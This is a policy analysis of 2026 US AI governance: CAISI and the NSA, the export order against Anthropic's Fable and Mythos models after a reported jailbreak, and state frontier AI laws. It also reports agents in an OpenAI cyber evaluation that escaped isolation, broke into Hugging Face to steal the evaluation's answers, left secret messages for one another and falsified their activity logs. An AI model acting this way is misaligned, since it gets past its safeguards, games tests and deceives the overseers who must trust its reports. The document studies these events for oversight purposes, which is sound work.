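Interest revived because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic released to 12 partner companies in April 2026. Mythos could find unknown software flaws and combine them into complete attacks without human help. Anthropic consulted national security agencies as it extended access to about 40 more companies. Commerce had offered testing to developers as a technical service. After Mythos, testing was also a way to learn about a possible weapon before anyone else had it.

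On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before their release. The announcement disappeared from NIST's website within days. A source familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI staff were told to take the page down and were given no explanation (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*). The White House and Commerce would not comment on the record.

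The web page may have been removed because a rival agency wanted the agreements out of sight. The White House was also preparing for Trump's trip to Beijing and trying to control what officials said about AI, which could also explain the removal. One White House official told Axios that any policy announcement would "come directly from the President". The removal alone doesn't establish which explanation is right, and nobody can apply the turf test without knowing who gave the instruction.

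The argument about an "FDA for AI" is easier to classify because the people involved spoke publicly. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying whether future AI systems should go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Wiles and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, quickly played this down. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". They were arguing about whether the government should approve models at all, not about which agency should do it.

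The best evidence of turf competition that spring is a proposal from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, to create a large AI evaluation center under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials objected, according to a partly second-hand account in The Next Web, that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spy agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. An industry source separately described to Axios a "tug-of-war" over whether testing belonged in Commerce or with the national security agencies.

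Both sides in this dispute wanted the government to examine powerful models before release. They disagreed over which agency should do it, so the turf test suggests a turf dispute. Commerce's objection also has some merit, though, and an official who cared only about getting good tests could have raised it. A developer might reasonably give an unreleased model to a standards laboratory and hesitate to give it to an agency that collects intelligence on foreigners, since many of the developer's customers are foreign.

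Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI on May 21 but canceled at the last minute, saying it could weaken America's advantage. The Next Web reports that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most capable models to report to the government. Allies of the technology industry had lobbied against it as a return to Biden's approach. They would have opposed the order even if Commerce and the intelligence agencies had been united, so the cancellation was mainly about policy. The agencies' quarrel may have made the order easier to stop, but the public record does not show that it influenced Trump's decision.

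### Executive Order 14409 puts Commerce in a supporting role

Trump signed a revised order on June 2 that does not mention CAISI. The published text distinguishes between officials who must act and those they must consult first, and this distinction shows how far Commerce had fallen behind other agencies.

| Task | Who carries it out | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
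| Create classified cyber tests and a voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST |
| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, other Pentagon officials as appropriate |

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, appears only in the middle row, as a body to consult. The NSA does not have to ask Commerce before it designates a model, even though Commerce had the government's only established program for testing unreleased models with their developers' consent. The Pentagon also bears the cost of publishing the order. Early descriptions were less clear about NIST's role. For example, Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) listed NIST and the White House science office among the bodies that would establish the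 classified process.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later section preserves any authority that an agency already has by law. The government could therefore still require licenses, although a developer could easily have taken the disclaimer as a promise that it would not. Commerce has a licensing power under export law, and used it against Anthropic ten days after the order.

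On paper, the security agencies had won the May contest, and they may have won it on the merits. The order defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities, which are close to the NSA's main work, and the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that CAISI's unclassified testers do not. A president who did not care which agency won could have made the same choice. The order does not mention biological or chemical dangers, which CAISI also evaluates.

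The agencies had until August 1 to create the framework. They finished it in August, but the White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, also found that many of the details were confidential. CAISSI has a role in the framework, as Reuters noted in October, but outsiders cannot check how large that role is or which agency prevails when CAISSI and the NSA disagree about a model.

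### How Amazon's finding led to an export order

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer protections, and only trusted organizations could use it. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable that got around some of its safeguards.

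Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a June 11 call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Treasury had no obvious power to stop a model's release, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had authority over export controls.

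The record of what followed comes from two Anthropic statements, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from unnamed sources, including those in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Reporters also obtained Lutnick's letters, and Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) quotes the second.

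| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Jassy tells White House officials, then Bessent, about the jailbreak | Unnamed sources in Herrera and Nolan |
| June 11–12 | At least five other companies call various senior officials | Unnamed sources in Axios |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source in Axios |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives, requiring a license for any foreign person's access | Anthropic |
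| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic takes both models offline worldwide | Herrera and Nolan |
| June 26 | Lutnick lets certain trusted partners use Mythos without a license | The letter, in Reddie |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| July 1 | Fable returns to the public | Anthropic |

The controls lasted 18 days. The order treated use of the models by any foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco asked Fable a question, that would count as an export to Canada. The order did not explicitly require a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and many of its own employees were foreign, so it turned the models off for everyone. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick about this, Lutnick said that was the goal, a US official told Axios.

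Those involved disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

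Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest public explanation of the order at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The letter came about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which would have left little time for new tests.

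The decision may have had older causes. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to the earlier Mythos, and officials approved it. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that these additions damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. On that account, Amazon's report gave officials an occasion to do what the NSA already wanted.

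Yet the government had also tested Fable before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the launch (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). A source close to the company told Axios, more cautiously, that they had not objected. If the reports about the NSA are also true, the government had not settled its view of the model when the company released it, two months before the framework that might have forced a decision.

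### CAISI and the NSA both check the repair

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA both judged the first changes inadequate, and agency heads gradually approved the later ones. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

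This is the clearest example of useful overlap in the federal record on AI. Two agencies with different expertise examined the same safeguards, and according to the official, neither accepted a weak fix. The extra protection depends on how independently they worked. If both concentrated on Amazon's report, both could have missed a different jailbreak.

Anthropic gave a different account of CAISI's judgment, saying that the center's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a flaw that testers want fixed. But Anthropic was defending its product, and the official who gave the other account was defending an order. A public report by CAISI would have helped readers decide between them, but by August the center had stopped publishing its test reports.

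### The doubtful legal basis

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce privately tell a company that an export needs a license because foreign military intelligence might obtain it. Commerce had often sent such "is informed" letters to block sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security called the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

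The main objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that they were still on the department's website in June. The House also passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. Another objection is that the regulation on military intelligence applies to specific countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered all foreigners.

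Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument from the rules on ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export. Giving them object code, the version a computer runs, does not, even though a skilled person can work backward from it to the source code. A Fable user gets even less, only the model's answers. Commerce could reply that rivals can collect huge numbers of answers and use them to train a copy, a technique called distillation that Anthropic has complained about. The article responds that the possibility of laborious copying does not make giving someone object code an export either.

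Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favorable to the government, calling its legal framework "facially plausible". Export rules cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped an attacker build hacking tools might qualify. That argument would justify controls on such answers, but a ban on the whole model would also depend on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which was the fact in dispute.

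Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Five days earlier, four House members from both parties had written to ask Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler told the House in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Commerce does not need their approval to issue an order by letter.

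The other agencies seem to have wanted the same thing as Commerce, although an agency that avoids consulting others can look as if it is guarding its turf. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly asked for export controls, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them. Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, according to the official in Axios. No account describes another department trying to take the decision from Commerce or keep out of it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) acknowledges that past hostility toward Anthropic may have made officials more willing to act, though its argument does not depend on this.

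The lack of a suitable statute explains the episode better than rivalry does. No law allowed an agency to pause a model for a few days while specialists checked a report, or to order a narrower fix, so officials used a law written for exports. Lifting the controls did not fill that gap. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter lifting them set no criteria for imposing them again and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

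Commerce nevertheless ended June with more influence than the executive order had given it. The NSA can designate a model, but Commerce had taken one off the market. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

### Did several channels help the warning get through?

Amazon's finding went to White House staff, then to Treasury and then to Commerce, while other companies were calling other officials. The process was untidy but fast. Anthropic, which heard first, regarded the jailbreak as minor. A single official channel would probably have run through CAISI, a small unit whose director had arrived only that spring. Bessent was already worried about Mythos and could quickly reach the people with the power to act. If he had ignored Jassy, the other companies' calls might still have alerted someone else.

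The number of calls to officials is a poor measure of the evidence behind them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had all found a way around Fable's safeguards while testing it. Axios said only that at least five other companies had called officials. The calls would have strongly supported Amazon's warning if each company had found a workaround independently, but would have added only urgency if the companies were passing on Amazon's report.

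Extra channels also let through more false alarms. Suppose each of three independent channels passes on a real danger with probability 0.7 and a mistaken one with probability 0.1, and any of them can trigger a shutdown. A real danger then leads to a shutdown about 97% of the time, but a mistaken report does so about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). These false alarms would matter little if the first response were a quick independent test, but they matter a great deal if the response is to cut off a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people used.

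Part of the warning also seems to have been lost as it was passed on. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models were a concern, but by the next evening the government had acted against one company. Officials may have had a good reason, if Mythos's cyber capabilities really did far exceed those of other models, but they published no comparison.

So the several channels probably helped the warning reach someone who could act, but they did nothing to establish whether the warning was correct. Rasser complains that "private, unvalidated corporate claims" could decide the outcome. Keeping many ways to report a danger but sending every report to the same testers would address much of that complaint without slowing the first call.

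### CAISSI comes under White House direction

CAISI, the unit best placed to do that checking, had unstable leadership and a small budget. In April, Commerce hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. The head of NIST has since run the center as acting director. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

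In August, members of Congress began to ask why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The Associated Press did not report who had made that decision or why, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the center. Rivalry, secrecy about cyber weapons and a wish to spare developers embarrassment could each explain it. Whatever the reason, the halt in publication weakened the center's position. In Carpenter's theory, an agency is safest when outsiders know it for something no other body does, and CAISI could offer public, unclassified test results, which the NSA could not.

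The plan to put three senior CAISSI officials under Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House became public in October. According to an account relayed by Reuters, an unnamed White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made AI decisions. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, reported Lutnick's earlier invitation to the two men.

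This was arguably turf competition. Cairncross's office had proposed in the spring to put AI evaluation under the intelligence director, and by the autumn Cairncross was due to direct Commerce's own evaluators. The stated reason was coordination, and neither official identified a policy on which Commerce and the White House disagreed.

Lutnick's invitation is harder to explain as turf competition. James Q. Wilson advised agency heads to be wary of joint ventures, and an official determined to keep CAISI would not normally offer a share of it to two White House officials. Lutnick may have thought sharing the unit was the best way to avoid losing it, or he may simply have wanted help with a problem that had grown beyond the department. It is also unclear whether presidential staff can compete for turf in the same sense as agencies. Kratsios and Cairncross work for the president, who was entitled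 to bring the unit under closer control, so the move could reflect Trump's preferences more than theirs.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff could change or suppress test results to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a unit can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to publish unwelcome findings.

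The June episode also suggests a danger in the other direction. When Congress asked what evidence supported the order against Anthropic, Kessler pointed to CAISI. If the White House directs the testers, the officials who want to restrict a company's model may also supervise the people who judge whether it is dangerous. An informal arrangement makes this hard to detect, because it leaves no order for Congress or a court to examine. CAISI's independence rested on custom, since no statute created or protects the unit.

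The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, was given a coordinating role as AI czar but not the evaluation center that Cairncross's office had proposed. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Clayton's task force is concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. In September, Trump had asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, and no agency had publicly claimed responsibility for doing so.

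## States and Washington in dispute over frontier AI law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to do some of what the federal government only asks them to do. President Trump wants to override state AI laws that he considers burdensome, but he cannot do so alone, and Congress has not yet overridden them.

### What California and New York require

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024. Its bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill.

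In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. An analysis for the California State Assembly described its approach as "very light-touch". The law requires no outside audits or kill switch. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, which are roughly the risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report certain incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. The office also receives regular assessments of the risks from models that developers use internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

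New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first quite different from California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers then replaced much of the act with text from SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

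| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | The same |
| New models | Publish a report on each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Serious incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Report to the Department of Financial Services (DFS) within 72 hours |
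| Risks from internal use | Send regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Send similar summaries to DFS |
| Registration | None | File an ownership statement with a new DFS office and help pay for it |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protections for developers' employees | New York's general labor law protects workers who report dangers |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and DFS |
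| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Power to write further rules | Limited | Broad, held by DFS |
| Federal substitute | The state may accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports | The same |

California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least about as strict, even if it does not require reports to California. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar power for New York's new office. Neither state lets a federal rule replace its requirement to publish a safety framework.

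### How much of a patchwork?

Critics' complaint that state AI laws create a patchwork of conflicting rules is fairly weak so far for large frontier developers. A developer can write one safety framework for both California and New York. The two states set different deadlines for incident reports, but a company can meet both by reporting to each state within 72 hours. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* said the amendments would leave the two states "largely converged".

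The combined penalties are also modest. A developer that repeatedly broke both laws could owe up to $4 million for a single violation that counted in both states. That is 0.8% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Most of the duties do not apply to small start-ups.

DFS could still write rules that move New York away from California. Illinois has already gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). The audits add a real cost but do not prevent a company from complying with the other two laws. All three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident".

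The complaint that state laws form a patchwork has more force for state AI law as a whole. States have written separate rules on hiring software, chatbots for children, training data and medical AI that often differ. California's legislature passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on the last day of its 2026 session, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). One of the resulting laws bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Others make California the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with an officially recognized system for auditing AI. A company that sells ordinary business software could therefore have more reason to complain than a frontier developer does.

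### Congress declines to ban state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. A Senate version made the ban a condition of new federal money for AI infrastructure. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise on a shorter ban collapsed. Still, the ban's supporters lacked the votes to pass it, even though Republicans controlled both chambers. Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill later that year, but that effort also failed.

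The ban would have set a federal ceiling on regulation with almost no floor, to use DeShazo and Freeman's terms for climate policy. This made it hard to support for senators who accepted the argument for uniformity but wanted some protection for children, artists or consumers.

### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that sought some of the same results through federal agencies. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), called for "a minimally burdensome national standard" and criticized a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes.

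The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws. Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list would lose access to certain leftover funds from a federal broadband program. Other agencies were to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that had no such law or signed a binding agreement not to enforce it while they received the money.

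The order also directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". It directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC had already asked in September whether it could preempt state AI laws, so it may have been seeking this authority before the order. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 23 others objected to the inquiry, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

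The FCC did not have to begin its task until Commerce had published its list, which also determined which states would lose broadband funds. Commerce's deadline passed in March 2026, and a May newsletter from Jenner & Block (2026) noted that the list had still not appeared.

The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published on March 20, 2026. In it, the White House urged Congress to preempt state laws that unduly burden AI and argued that states should not regulate model development at all. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their power to protect children. The White House also advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly govern how companies develop and test models, so a law based on the proposal would probably preempt both, and no dedicated federal regulator would take over the oversight they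 provide.

### Why an order cannot preempt state law

The Constitution makes federal laws and treaties superior to state law. An executive order is an instruction to the federal government, and can displace state law only if it relies on a power that Congress or the Constitution gave the president. No statute gives the president general authority over how companies develop AI. The order at issue implicitly reflects this limit, since it directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and calls on Congress to legislate.

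Federal agencies also cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given them that power, as the Supreme Court held in 1986. The FCC has broad authority over telephone and radio services, but AI models are neither. The FCC's history also weakens its case for preemption. After it gave up most of its authority over broadband in 2017, a federal appeals court ruled that it could not forbid states from writing their own net neutrality rules. California's rules survived a later challenge.

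The FTC can use a policy statement to explain how it interprets the law, but the statement does not bind courts. The FTC Act has coexisted with state consumer-protection laws for decades, so the agency would have to identify a real conflict between the Act and a state AI law. A state law that forced a model to give false answers might create one, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not dictate models' answers.

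The funding conditions may put more pressure on states, because a state might drop a law before any court rules on the condition. But an agency can attach only conditions that Congress has authorized, and the Supreme Court has said conditions must relate to the purpose of the program. A California requirement that OpenAI publish a safety framework has little to do with a program that pays for laying cable to rural homes.

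The task force can also argue that a state law violates the Constitution, for example that SB 53 interferes with interstate commerce because a California rule affects a model that people use everywhere. The Supreme Court made this argument harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, but the ban applied equally to local farmers. SB 53 also treats developers inside and outside California the same.

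The First Amendment probably offers a better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because those parts compelled companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A developer could make the same objection to a requirement to describe catastrophic risks. California could reply that SB 53 requires companies to disclose facts about their own safety practices, as many product-safety laws do, and lets them redact trade secrets.

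### The lawsuits so far

Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and users of AI to reduce the risk of bias in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI regulation, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

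Unlike xAI, the Justice Department argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A federal court paused enforcement, and Colorado lawmakers turned to a compromise bill that dropped the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the starting date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The lawsuit probably sped up these changes, but Colorado had been reconsidering the law since its governor signed it with reservations.

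xAI had also sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes developers of generative AI disclose information about their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. This is mildly encouraging for SB 53, which also relies on disclosure, though a preliminary ruling about training data doesn't decide whether a state can demand risk assessments.

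Neither the Justice Department nor any developer is known to have sued to strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The equal-protection argument made against Colorado would not work against either law, because neither deals with discrimination. Large developers may also see little reason to sue over duties that resemble what they already do voluntarily.

### SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and no public penalty followed. The dispute showed a weakness in a law that enforces companies' own promises, since companies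 write those promises and have a strong incentive to leave them vague.

A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment meant to be isolated. Agents running on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the evaluation. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local.

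The Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) sets out the legal argument. SB 53 has four categories of reportable incident, and three require injury, death or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

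Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met the first two conditions, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were more doubtful that a break-in with limited financial harm showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They also objected that the rule requires a developer to report only if the model was deceptive, when a regulator may need the report to find out whether it was.

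In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported more evidence of deception. Agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had voluntarily given the researchers access but limited their work to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

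A poorly drafted statute explains this gap better than agency reluctance does. The Office of Emergency Services read its authority narrowly, as an agency avoiding an unfamiliar and technically difficult task might, but the wording of the law supports its reading, and the legislature had deliberately made the law narrow. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that even OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it that month.

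California Attorney General Bonta then acted under older laws than SB 53. He opened an investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September and sued it in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

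Overlap was useful here, because the attorney general could act when the emergency office did not. The FTC may provide a further check. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that reports of a widening FTC inquiry into OpenAI and other developers emerged shortly before Bonta announced the subpoena. In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents including a false tip to Philadelphia police and access to an Australian health database. Private plaintiffs normally have to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for these groups.

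### The argument for state laws and the argument for one national law

Supporters of the state laws point out that Washington has had years to pass its own. When he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The main federal arrangement for frontier models is voluntary, covers only cyber capabilities and is largely secret. If California had waited for Congress, the public would have no legal right to read a developer's safety framework.

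State laws also produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early but may act too late if they wait. Requiring companies to disclose what they know is an easy way to learn which rules are needed. This argument has support outside Democratic states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

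Supporters of one national law point out that a developer usually offers the same model across the country. If California required a change to the model itself, people in Texas would probably get the changed version, although they had no vote on it. Having fifty state offices read similar incident reports would also waste the time of scarce experts. Representative Ro Khanna, one of the California Democrats who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret his opposition, because federal regulation would be better.

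States are at their weakest on national security. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting laws, say that states will often lack the "resources, expertise, and political legitimacy" to deal with it. A state office cannot easily check a report against classified intelligence about foreign hackers. Some state laws also restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models, so a warning could stay in an Illinois office while the NSA looked for the same information. The states' experience with investment advisers is another reason for caution, because the offices with the fewest staff had the worst results. California is trying to build expertise. Bonta said in February that he was "beefing up" a program on AI oversight, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. One of the Carnegie report's contributors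 has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the report went to OpenAI.

These weaknesses are good reasons to pass a federal statute and to share state reports with federal agencies, but much weaker reasons to abolish the reports before such a statute exists.

This dispute is more about policy than turf. The administration wants few rules for developers, and the states want more. California and New York were also willing to let an equivalent federal rule replace their own incident reporting. Officials guarding their territory would be less likely to offer that. Turf still plays some part, since the states decide for themselves whether a federal rule is equivalent, and Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI. The White House proposal would bar states from regulating AI development, even with rules identical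 to federal ones.

### If preemption came without a federal standard

If Congress adopted the administration's proposal and passed nothing else on frontier models, a developer could stop publishing a safety framework, or publish one and ignore it, although the FTC might sue if the developer misled customers. The developer would not have to report serious incidents to a state. California's special protections for employees who raise safety concerns would probably end. Commerce Department testing of the developer's models would remain voluntary.

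The developer would still face legal risk. If the preemption bill preserved states' general laws, a suit like Bonta's might survive. But such suits usually come after someone has been hurt, and officials would have fewer reports to alert them. The federal government could also intervene abruptly through export controls, as it did with Anthropic in June, without first publishing a standard for the company to meet.

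Large developers would still have obligations in Europe. Arnold and Llerena note that under the EU's AI Act, information about incidents will go to the European AI Office, and American officials might have to ask Europe to share it. Preemption would therefore save companies that sell in both markets less work than it might seem, and American regulators would lose their own right to the information.

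Congress has created this kind of gap before. When it removed most swaps from the CFTC's jurisdiction in 2000, it also barred states from applying their gambling laws to swaps. Some of those laws were a century old and poorly suited to modern finance, and overriding them gave dealers the legal certainty they wanted. But it also meant that no state could step in when federal regulators did not act.

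## How AI companies choose allies among regulators

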